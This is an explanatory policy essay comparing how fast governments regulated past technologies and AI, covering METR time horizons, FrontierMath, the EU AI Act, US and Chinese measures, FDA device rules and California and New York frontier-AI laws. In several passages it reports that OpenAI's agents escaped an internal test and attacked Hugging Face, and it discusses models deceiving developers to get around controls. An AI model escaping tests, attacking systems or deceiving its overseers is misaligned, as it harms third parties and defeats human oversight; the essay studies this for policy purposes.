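People who oppose early regulation often cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. A parliamentary committee had judged steam carriages safe in 1831, and it took Parliament another 30 years to pass its first national law on road locomotives. The stricter 1865 Act limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag.

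Parliament wrote the 1865 Act with heavy steam engines in mind, because they damaged roads and frightened horses. But the Act covered any locomotive not powered by animals, so it also applied to the petrol car, which appeared 20 years later. Parliament relaxed the rules in 1878 but did not exempt light vehicles until 1896, 31 years after the Act. The Act probably discouraged some people from building cars in Britain, although nobody knows how large the industry would otherwise have been. Legislating early did less harm than defining locomotives so broadly and taking so long to change the definition.

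European rules on genetically modified crops also came early. In 1990, 16 years after the DNA letter and six years before American farmers began planting such crops on a large scale, the European Community began to require approval before anyone released a modified organism into the environment. Regulators approved several products, but in October 1998 several member states began blocking new approvals, and none went through until May 2004. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules. European farmers still grow only one modified crop, a type of maize. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to relax the rules for some plants made with newer techniques.

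Scientific reviews have found that approved genetically modified foods are no more dangerous to eat than conventional ones, so the restrictions look excessive if their purpose was to protect health. Some Europeans also objected to corporate control of seeds or to effects on wildlife, and food-safety studies cannot settle those objections. Berg notes that countries that kept modified crops out of their food supply accepted medicines made with the same technology. Patients could see how the medicines helped them, while shoppers gained little from a crop that was easier to farm.

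### What set the speed?

The response to recombinant DNA was fast mainly because the scientists who asked for a pause controlled the work. They would have run the experiments themselves, and most of them depended on NIH for money. Berg adds that the scientists settled the issue before a lasting opposition could form, and doubts that the same approach would work where people have strong financial interests or deep ethical disagreements.

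AI researchers have less control over their field than biologists had in 1974. The Genetic Literacy Project compares the 1974 letter with the 2023 letter calling for a pause on AI, but in 2023 company executives decided whether to train the next model, and they carried on. No public agency could stop them by withholding grants, because companies and investors pay for most frontier AI. In this respect AI resembles CFCs, which companies also controlled and had reason to defend.

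Having few actors also helped, but mostly when they were willing to cooperate. In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it could not agree with the Soviet Union on how to control them. A few chemical companies made a large share of the world's CFCs, and governments found it easier to act once those companies had something else to sell. Like nuclear weapons, frontier models come from a small number of developers, mostly in two rival countries, and require large facilities that inspectors could find. Vermeer suggests that such AI might suit international controls like those on nuclear technology, and compares AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain with genetic engineering. A downloadable model is closer to gene editing because one person can misuse it without anyone's permission.

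The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) argues that no earlier template fits AI, because AI improves rapidly, has uses almost everywhere and costs almost nothing to copy. These differences are a good reason not to adopt an old system whole, but they don't rule out comparing AI with each earlier case one factor at a time.

A ban is easier to accept when good substitutes exist. Drug makers can produce mirror molecules by chemical synthesis without making mirror bacteria, so they would lose little if governments banned the bacteria. Banning frontier AI models would mean giving up much more, since specialised models can replace them only for some tasks. In this respect AI is more like recombinant DNA, which had no good substitute either. Scientists moved quickly in that case by allowing most of the work to continue under safeguards.

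Visible harm also speeds up a response. Anyone could understand a picture of the ozone hole, while earlier estimates of gradual depletion had been easy to dispute. Some harm from AI, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, is visible in the same way. But the evidence on whether a future model might escape human control still consists of forecasts and laboratory tests, much like the evidence on the danger from mirror bacteria.

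### Do institutions need a disaster?

Disasters have often made legislators act on proposals that were already waiting. In the autumn of 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Congress had been considering stronger drug laws for five years when, by June 1938, it passed one requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. Countries had similarly laid the groundwork for protecting the ozone layer in the Vienna Convention before the ozone hole was discovered. Arms-control talks were also under way before the near-disaster of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, and the test ban followed ten months later.

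Institutions can be slow to respond even when the remedy is obvious. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Almost two years later, in December 2026, congressional negotiators agreed to require tracking equipment that investigators said could have prevented the collision (Carter, 2026, *Lawmakers strike bipartisan aviation safety deal after deadly DC midair crash*).

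A disaster can also change policy on an unrelated technology. In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The scandal damaged trust in food regulators just as the first genetically modified crops were reaching Europe.

Much of the harm from AI so far has been limited enough for legislators to learn from it. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, for example, did little lasting damage. But if the worst fears about loss of control are right, the first large accident could do permanent damage, as one with mirror bacteria could. A government can plan to learn from ordinary accidents, but it would need safeguards against that kind before one happened.

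### How far can these cases be trusted?

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened or because people still argue about them. Warnings that people ignored without harm mostly go unrecorded, as do rules that worked so well that nobody remembers the problem. A sceptical blog post, also called *Mirror Life*, says that past calls for bans were repeatedly followed by benefits rather than disasters. That fits recombinant DNA, but CFCs were damaging the ozone layer as predicted. Including tobacco and fossil fuels, where industry delayed action for decades, would make the average response look much slower.

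The intervals also depend on the starting date and on what counts as a response. Institutions responded to mirror bacteria within months if we count from 2024, but took more than 30 years if we count from 1992. A funding rule, a criminal law and a treaty can all count as responses, though they take very different amounts of work.

There are also too few cases to separate the causes. In the recombinant DNA case, the scientists controlled the work, depended on one funder and faced little organised opposition, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Herzog and Parson compared twelve historical moratoria to see what might work for climate engineering. Twelve cases are better than seven, but still too few to measure each factor's effect.

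Nobody can observe what would have happened if institutions had responded differently. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that could be due to treaties, deterrence or luck. Laboratories would probably have been just as safe without the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, although the scientists could not have known that at the time.

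## How fast have governments acted on AI, compared with the technology?

Between July 2025 and September 2026, the best score on one of the hardest mathematics tests for AI rose from about 5% to 97.6%. During the same period, the European Union postponed the main duties in its AI law, and the US Congress passed no law on frontier models. China and the White House have sometimes acted within months, mostly by using powers they already had or asking companies for promises.

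### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, the evaluator that studied Anthropic's pace of development, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

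The horizon describes how hard a task is, and agents usually finish these tasks much faster than people. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In METR's first data, for 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR updated in November 2026. Horizons grow by a factor of a little over three each year at the old rate and eight at the new one. In the update, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

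The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Before the November update, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

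Two doublings may also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The plot may overstate how much models improved as their horizons rose from 2 to 30 minutes.

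A bigger doubt is about work that a computer cannot grade. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Still, the best recent models reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

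Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. This is a good reason not to apply the trend to a whole job. The trend may still hold for self-contained tasks like those METR tests, and some dangerous work, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, is self-contained.

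### FrontierMath

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, have risen even more steeply. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its hardest level, Tier 4. Each spent some weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question that a computer can mark. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Epoch AI warned at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Claude Fable 5 later scored 90.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. By then, at least one model had solved each problem, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

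The first and last scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to more than half of the Tier 4 problems, but that access probably doesn't explain the rise. An earlier OpenAI model, which scored 38% overall, solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of those it had, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

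A percentage cannot go above 100, so a saturated test cannot show how far models have improved beyond it. Models score much lower on harder tests. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 open problems, giving each model a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them, and the others settled none. Outside controlled tests, AI had already resolved several open problems, including the unit distance conjecture in geometry.

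Together, the two measures show that on work a computer can check, models have improved a great deal within a year, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a bill. Neither measure gives a single rate of progress for AI as a whole.

### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Member states agreed their position in December 2022, and the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. At METR's older rate of seven months per doubling, time horizons grew about fiftyfold over that period.

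The Act's rules were set to apply in stages after it entered into force. Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The longest part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties in that part were due to apply in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

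In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the duties would have applied. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies will therefore first face the duties more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

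The EU took only eight months to pass the amendment. The same law also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had taken effect. European institutions can evidently legislate within a year when the change is narrow and they broadly agree on it.

### The United States

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require these reports regularly. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

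Trump's administration preferred agreements with the companies. On 29 September 2026, six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

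The Accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, four months after the signing. That is quick, but a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

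Congress has legislated on one narrow harm. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made by AI. Senators introduced the bill in June 2024, and Trump signed it eleven months later.

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The agency took public comments for a month and issued the final rules with six other agencies in July, effective 15 August. In response to the comments, it dropped a requirement that companies guarantee the accuracy of what their systems generated, and instead asked them to take effective steps to improve it. It also exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public.

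The agencies could move this fast because they wrote the rules under existing laws on data and cybersecurity, so the legislature did not have to vote. They had also regulated recommendation algorithms and synthetic media in the previous two years, and could extend the same registration system to chatbots. But the rules deal largely with the content chatbots produce for the public, which must uphold "core socialist values", so they are weak evidence of how quickly China would act against hacking or loss of control.

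On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) explains that the draft immediately required companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and that this requirement lasts until a final list replaces the draft.

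| Change | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | Draft, April 2023 | In force, August 2023 | 4 months |
| White House Accord | Signing, September 2026 | Minimum standards due, January 2027 | 4 months |
| EU Digital Omnibus | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
| US Take It Down Act | Bill, June 2024 | Signature, May 2025 | 11 months |
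| *Best FrontierMath Tier 4 score, from about 5% to 97.6%* | *July 2025* | *September 2026* | *14 months* |
| EU AI Act as a whole | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | First duties apply, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |

### Agency rules, standards and court cases

Passing a law is often only the first stage. In the United States, an agency usually has to draft detailed rules, publish them for comment, answer the comments, send major rules to the White House for review and then defend them in court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed 16 rules through this process in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took about four years on average, and the slowest took nearly fourteen. Its *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the safety standards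 issued by the federal workplace regulator since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average.

Some scholars doubt that American rulemaking is slow in general. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Jason and Susan Yackee studied decades of Interior Department rules and found only weak evidence that procedural requirements had seriously slowed the department down. This is compatible with the GAO's findings, because most rules are routine and the GAO examined more important ones. Rules for frontier models would be new, technical and worth contesting, so the GAO's averages are probably the better guide to how long they would take.

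Technical standards add more time. A law may require a system to be "accurate" or "robust", and a standard tells engineers how to test for that. The International Organization for Standardization says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. In 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a less formal document, took much less time. Independent experts began drafting it in the autumn of 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about two months late.

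Courts vary more in how quickly they act. The publisher Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up, in May 2020 for copying its legal material to train an AI search tool. A judge ruled on the main copyright defence in February 2025, four years after Ross had shut down. Authors who sued Anthropic over its training data in August 2024 got a ruling within a year and a $1.5 billion settlement soon afterwards. Courts can sometimes keep up with a company, but they act only after someone sues, and a settlement ends the case before a higher court can set a precedent for other companies.

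Testing takes the least time, but even testers fall behind. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and in mid-2026 it still had not published time horizons for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR says its capacity is limited. A government agency that had to test every frontier model before release would need considerably more staff than METR has.

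### Lack of capacity, choice and reversal

A long gap between a technology and a rule can have several causes, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which. One cause is too little capacity, as with the missing European standards. Many member states were also late in naming the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act. More money, more staff and an earlier start would have helped with both.

At least since January 2025, the lack of a US federal law on frontier models has been a policy choice rather than a result of slow government. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Britain likewise chose to rely on its existing regulators. Extra staff or quicker procedures would not change these choices, whether or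 not they are right.

The same administration used its existing export-control powers against Claude Fable 5 three days after the model's release, so an inability to act quickly is a poor explanation for the absence of other federal rules.

When governments reverse a policy, they waste the time already spent on it. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, too short for the Commerce Department to complete one reporting rule. In January 2025 the department also published limits on exports of advanced chips and model weights, then announced in May that it would withdraw them, two days before most companies had to comply. A president can sign an executive order quickly, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. A statute takes longer to pass but usually survives a change of government.

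The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus partly because the standards were not ready, which would have left companies to comply without knowing exactly how, and partly because it wanted to cut the cost of regulation for European business. Under its original proposal, the duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that standards were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will now not begin until December 2027 even if the standards are ready a year earlier.

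### Does the comparison mislead?

It may seem unfair to compare a benchmark with a statute, because a law written in general terms can stay useful while time horizons double many times. Fraud laws do not need an amendment for each new kind of fraud, and the AI Act's ban on social scoring applies however capable a model is. Emergency powers and liability for negligence also cover AI without mentioning it.

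The high-risk duties were postponed by 16 months for the first group of systems. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow sixteenfold in that time. But a rule that employers must check hiring software for bias is about as useful for a strong model as for a weak one. The harm from the delay depends mainly on how many people apply for jobs through unchecked software in the meantime, which METR does not measure.

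General wording, however, moves the hard decisions from legislators to agencies, standards bodies and judges, which are often the slowest parts of the system. Some rules, such as thresholds for computing power, also depend directly on what models can do or how developers build them. And a general law can fail to cover a new kind of event, as rules on model releases failed to cover the escape of OpenAI's agents.

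A fairer measure is the time from when a harm appears to when an enforceable rule covers it. By that measure the Take It Down Act looks much slower than in the table, because people had been sharing fake sexual images made with AI since 2017, more than seven years before the act passed. The ban on nudification apps also came years after the first such apps. For agents that escape from tests, the period began only in the summer of 2026, and by early December the United States had voluntary promises but no federal law written for the problem. Five months is a short time for any legislature, but it is longer than the latest doubling time for AI.

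### What the November 2026 election changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Subpoenas could have an early effect, because a committee can demand documents from AI companies without passing a law, and could learn things the companies have not disclosed voluntarily.

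New AI legislation is more likely since the election, but far from certain. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the chances of strong legislation had risen greatly. Any bill still needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, and his administration still prefers voluntary agreements.

The way Congress drafts a law would also affect how soon companies have to comply. Suppose Trump signed a bill in mid-2027 that left the details to an agency. If the agency took four years, the average for the GAO's 16 rules, companies would first have to comply in 2031. Congress could avoid much of that wait by writing the most urgent duties and their start dates into the statute itself. Those duties include prompt reporting of escapes and outside tests of the kind Amodei proposes.

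## Is sector-by-sector regulation enough?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, authorised its first AI device in 1995 and has never needed a general AI law to regulate such devices. Supporters of sector-specific regulation want regulators in other fields to do the same, each adjusting its own rules as problems appear.

### How an AI medical device gets approved

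The FDA asks for more evidence when a device could do more harm. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually seeks 510(k) clearance by showing that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. If nothing comparable exists, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA judges the device on its own merits and sets conditions for later devices of the same kind. The riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

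IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, took the De Novo route. The software looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and, without a specialist's input, decides whether the patient should see a specialist. In its maker's trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care clinics, the software correctly identified about 87% of those who had more than mild disease and 90% of those who did not. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. In 2020 a rival company got clearance for a similar product by comparing it with IDx-DR.

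This procedure assumes that a product stays much the same after approval. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety, but AI developers improve their products by retraining them, often several times a year. In April 2019 the FDA suggested approving some updates in advance. Congress gave the agency clear authority to do so in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

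Under the guidance, a maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain and test the software for each change, and assesses the risks. Suppose a company sells software that spots bleeding in brain scans and wants it to work with a new brand of scanner. The plan would state which scans the company must use to test the software and how accurate the results must be. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. The company would need a new application to extend the software to children if the plan did not cover that use.

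These plans let a regulator keep up with frequent updates without giving up control. But the FDA took more than five and a half years to go from its first proposal to final guidance, so even an experienced regulator with a good idea can be slow to change its own procedures.

### How good is the evidence behind these devices?

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, and 76% were for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted ten authorisations in the first ten years and 253 in 2024. Of the 1,247 devices then on the list, 96% had received 510(k) clearance, which often requires no clinical trial.

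Published clinical evidence for authorised AI medical devices is limited. In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for clinical tests of 521 such devices. They found none for 43% of them, and randomised trials for only 22 devices. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some more than once, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

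Companies may have given the FDA test results they never published, and many recalls involve a software fix rather than injured patients. The agency says it reviews each device's overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the maker studied a suitable range of patients (AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*). Still, the number of authorisations shows that a sector regulator can process many AI products, but it doesn't show that the products help patients.

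By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. A regulator can check a program that looks for one disease against the right answers, but this is harder with a chatbot, which can give advice on any symptom in any words. A change plan is also of little use if a device runs on another company's general-purpose model and that company changes the model without asking the device's maker.

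### The advantages of working one field at a time

Sector regulators already employ people who understand their field. An FDA reviewer knows what a missed tumour does to a patient, and a banking supervisor knows how a lender can hide discrimination in a credit score. Regulators also have the legal power to inspect companies and order them to stop selling a product, so they don't have to wait for new legislation.

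Sector regulators' powers cover more of AI than people sometimes assume. Chesterman argues that AI mostly speeds up and changes activities that jurisdictions already cover, unlike space travel, which opened a field with no law. On this view, governments can deal with many cases of biased or unsafe AI by making sure that human rights and product liability law apply to it.

Regulating a specific use also lets officials learn from actual harm. If hospitals report that a device misses bleeding in older patients, the FDA can require better tests for that group without guessing what AI in general will do. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's economic model also supports limiting a new technology in the sectors where mistakes would do the most damage.

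A mistaken rule does less damage when it applies to only one field. If the FDA asks too much of AI scanners, patients lose a useful tool but banks and schools are unaffected. Chesterman gives the contrasting example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, whose terms were so broad that, read literally, they made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail.

### Harm that arises before any product reaches a sector

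Sector regulators can do little about what happens inside an AI company before anyone sells a product in their field. For example, a spy might steal a model's weights, or a model might become able to help people make biological weapons. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, no hospital, bank or employer was using the models involved, so a health regulator would have had no product to inspect.

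Anthropic had argued for a different approach in *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, which urged governments to act within eighteen months. It proposed that AI developers publish their safety policies and the results of risk tests, with some way for outsiders to verify them. Governments would give developers reasons to improve weak policies, and would keep the rules simple and limited to the most serious risks.

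The essay explained why regulating each use would not be enough. Companies sell chatbots as general products, and the same chatbot can summarise a contract or help someone write malicious code. Many business products also let customers type anything into the underlying model. Training such a model takes enormous amounts of money and hardware, so a government can find the developer much more easily than it can track thousands of uses. Anthropic accepted that regulation by use might make more sense for some business products.

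At the time, Anthropic said that its models added relatively little to the dangers from existing software and the internet, but that the risk was growing quickly. The best score it cited on a test of real software problems had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. The eighteen months it had warned about ended in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, which fits the warning well. By then, California had a law in force and New York had passed one, but Congress had not.

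Some uses of AI have no obvious regulator. A company that sells an AI friend may avoid medical rules by not claiming to treat anything, even if its customers are depressed. Where several regulators have authority, they may repeat each other's work. If a hospital, a bank and a school all use one model, three agencies may each test it for the same weakness, when one good test would have served all of them.

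### Britain's course from 2023 to 2026

Britain has relied on existing regulators more openly than most countries. In a white paper in March 2023, the Conservative government said it would not create an AI regulator or pass an AI law for the time being. Instead, it asked bodies such as the medicines, financial and data-protection regulators to apply five principles:

- AI systems should be safe and secure.
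- People should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI.
- AI should treat people fairly.
- Someone should be accountable for each system.
- People should be able to challenge harmful decisions.

The principles had no legal force of their own. The government expected to watch for gaps and said it might later require regulators to take the principles into account. In November 2023 it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and set up an institute to test frontier models. This added significantly to the sector approach, because no existing regulator had the staff to do that work. The institute could not require companies to give it access to their models, so it depended on agreements with them.

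In February 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million to build their skills and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April. It also accepted that the most capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding rules, because their risks span every regulator's remit.

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That month's King's Speech, which set out the new government's plans, said ministers would seek suitable legislation but did not name a bill. In early 2025 the government shifted its emphasis to economic growth and renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. By mid-2025 ministers had delayed the bill until at least the next session of Parliament.

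On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes this as a possible tipping point, after which people might be unable to understand or control how AI improves itself. Burnham called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts should check the developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

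Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt these in a "Manchester Compact". He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered defences against hackers and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The only bill named in the announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and require these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These are sensible protections against an attacker who uses AI, but they place no duties on the company that trains the attacker's model. Burnham only asked AI developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. More than three and a half years after the white paper, the government's binding proposals still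 dealt with sectors, even though it described the danger in terms of models.

By not legislating, Britain avoided a detailed law based on the models of 2023, and its institute gained several years' experience of testing new ones. But during those years Britain had no legal right to see a model that a company preferred to keep private.

### What California and New York require of developers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI bill SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This objection is the central argument for regulating uses of AI. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

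SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Large developers have to publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one event. The law largely leaves the framework's content to them. According to the California State Assembly analysis of the bill, a company has to say whether and how it assesses these risks. It then has to follow its own plan. The law also protects whistleblowers.

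New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, because she thought its duties were not specific enough. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, is much closer to California's law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
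| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Who oversees it | The emergency services office receives reports, and the attorney general can seek fines | A new office in the financial regulator, which can write further rules |
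| Independent audit | Optional | Optional |

Large developers will also have to pay for New York's new office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This lets the state hire experts without competing for money in each year's budget. The office's power to write rules may matter even more, because the office can ask for new kinds of information without waiting for the legislature.

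Both laws dropped compulsory outside audits during negotiations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that Illinois has since passed a similar law that requires them. The same study found that the strictest state bills failed, while bills close to companies' existing practices passed. This helps explain how the states acted while Congress did not. It also means the laws initially changed little at the largest companies.

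### Has SB 53 worked?

The first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, believed OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). Holding companies to their own commitments lets outsiders check whether they comply, but it also gives companies a reason to commit to less.

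The attack on Hugging Face in July was a much harder test. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency services office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. The outside researchers who investigated could examine only an 18-day period, and they agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

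Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law did not clearly require the incident involving OpenAI's agents to be reported. SB 53 defines four kinds of reportable incident, and New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three of the four require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The agents' behaviour may have met some of these conditions, but it is much less clear that it met all of them.

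Under that definition, a developer might not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even without harm, as well as unexpected behaviour that shows a dangerous ability or a security failure. They point out that officials often need a report to work out whether the risk has increased, so the law should not require proof of increased risk before a report is due. Companies could file most reports at regular intervals, which would cost them less, and face short deadlines only for the worst events.

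Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible because the vetoed bill counted some autonomous behaviour and the theft of a model as incidents if they raised the risk of severe harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. It would also have required yearly outside audits. But lawyers could have argued about whether this attack raised the risk enough, and an audit might not have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment. The attack is stronger evidence against the reasoning in Newsom's veto, since the models had not been deployed in any setting, high-risk or otherwise.

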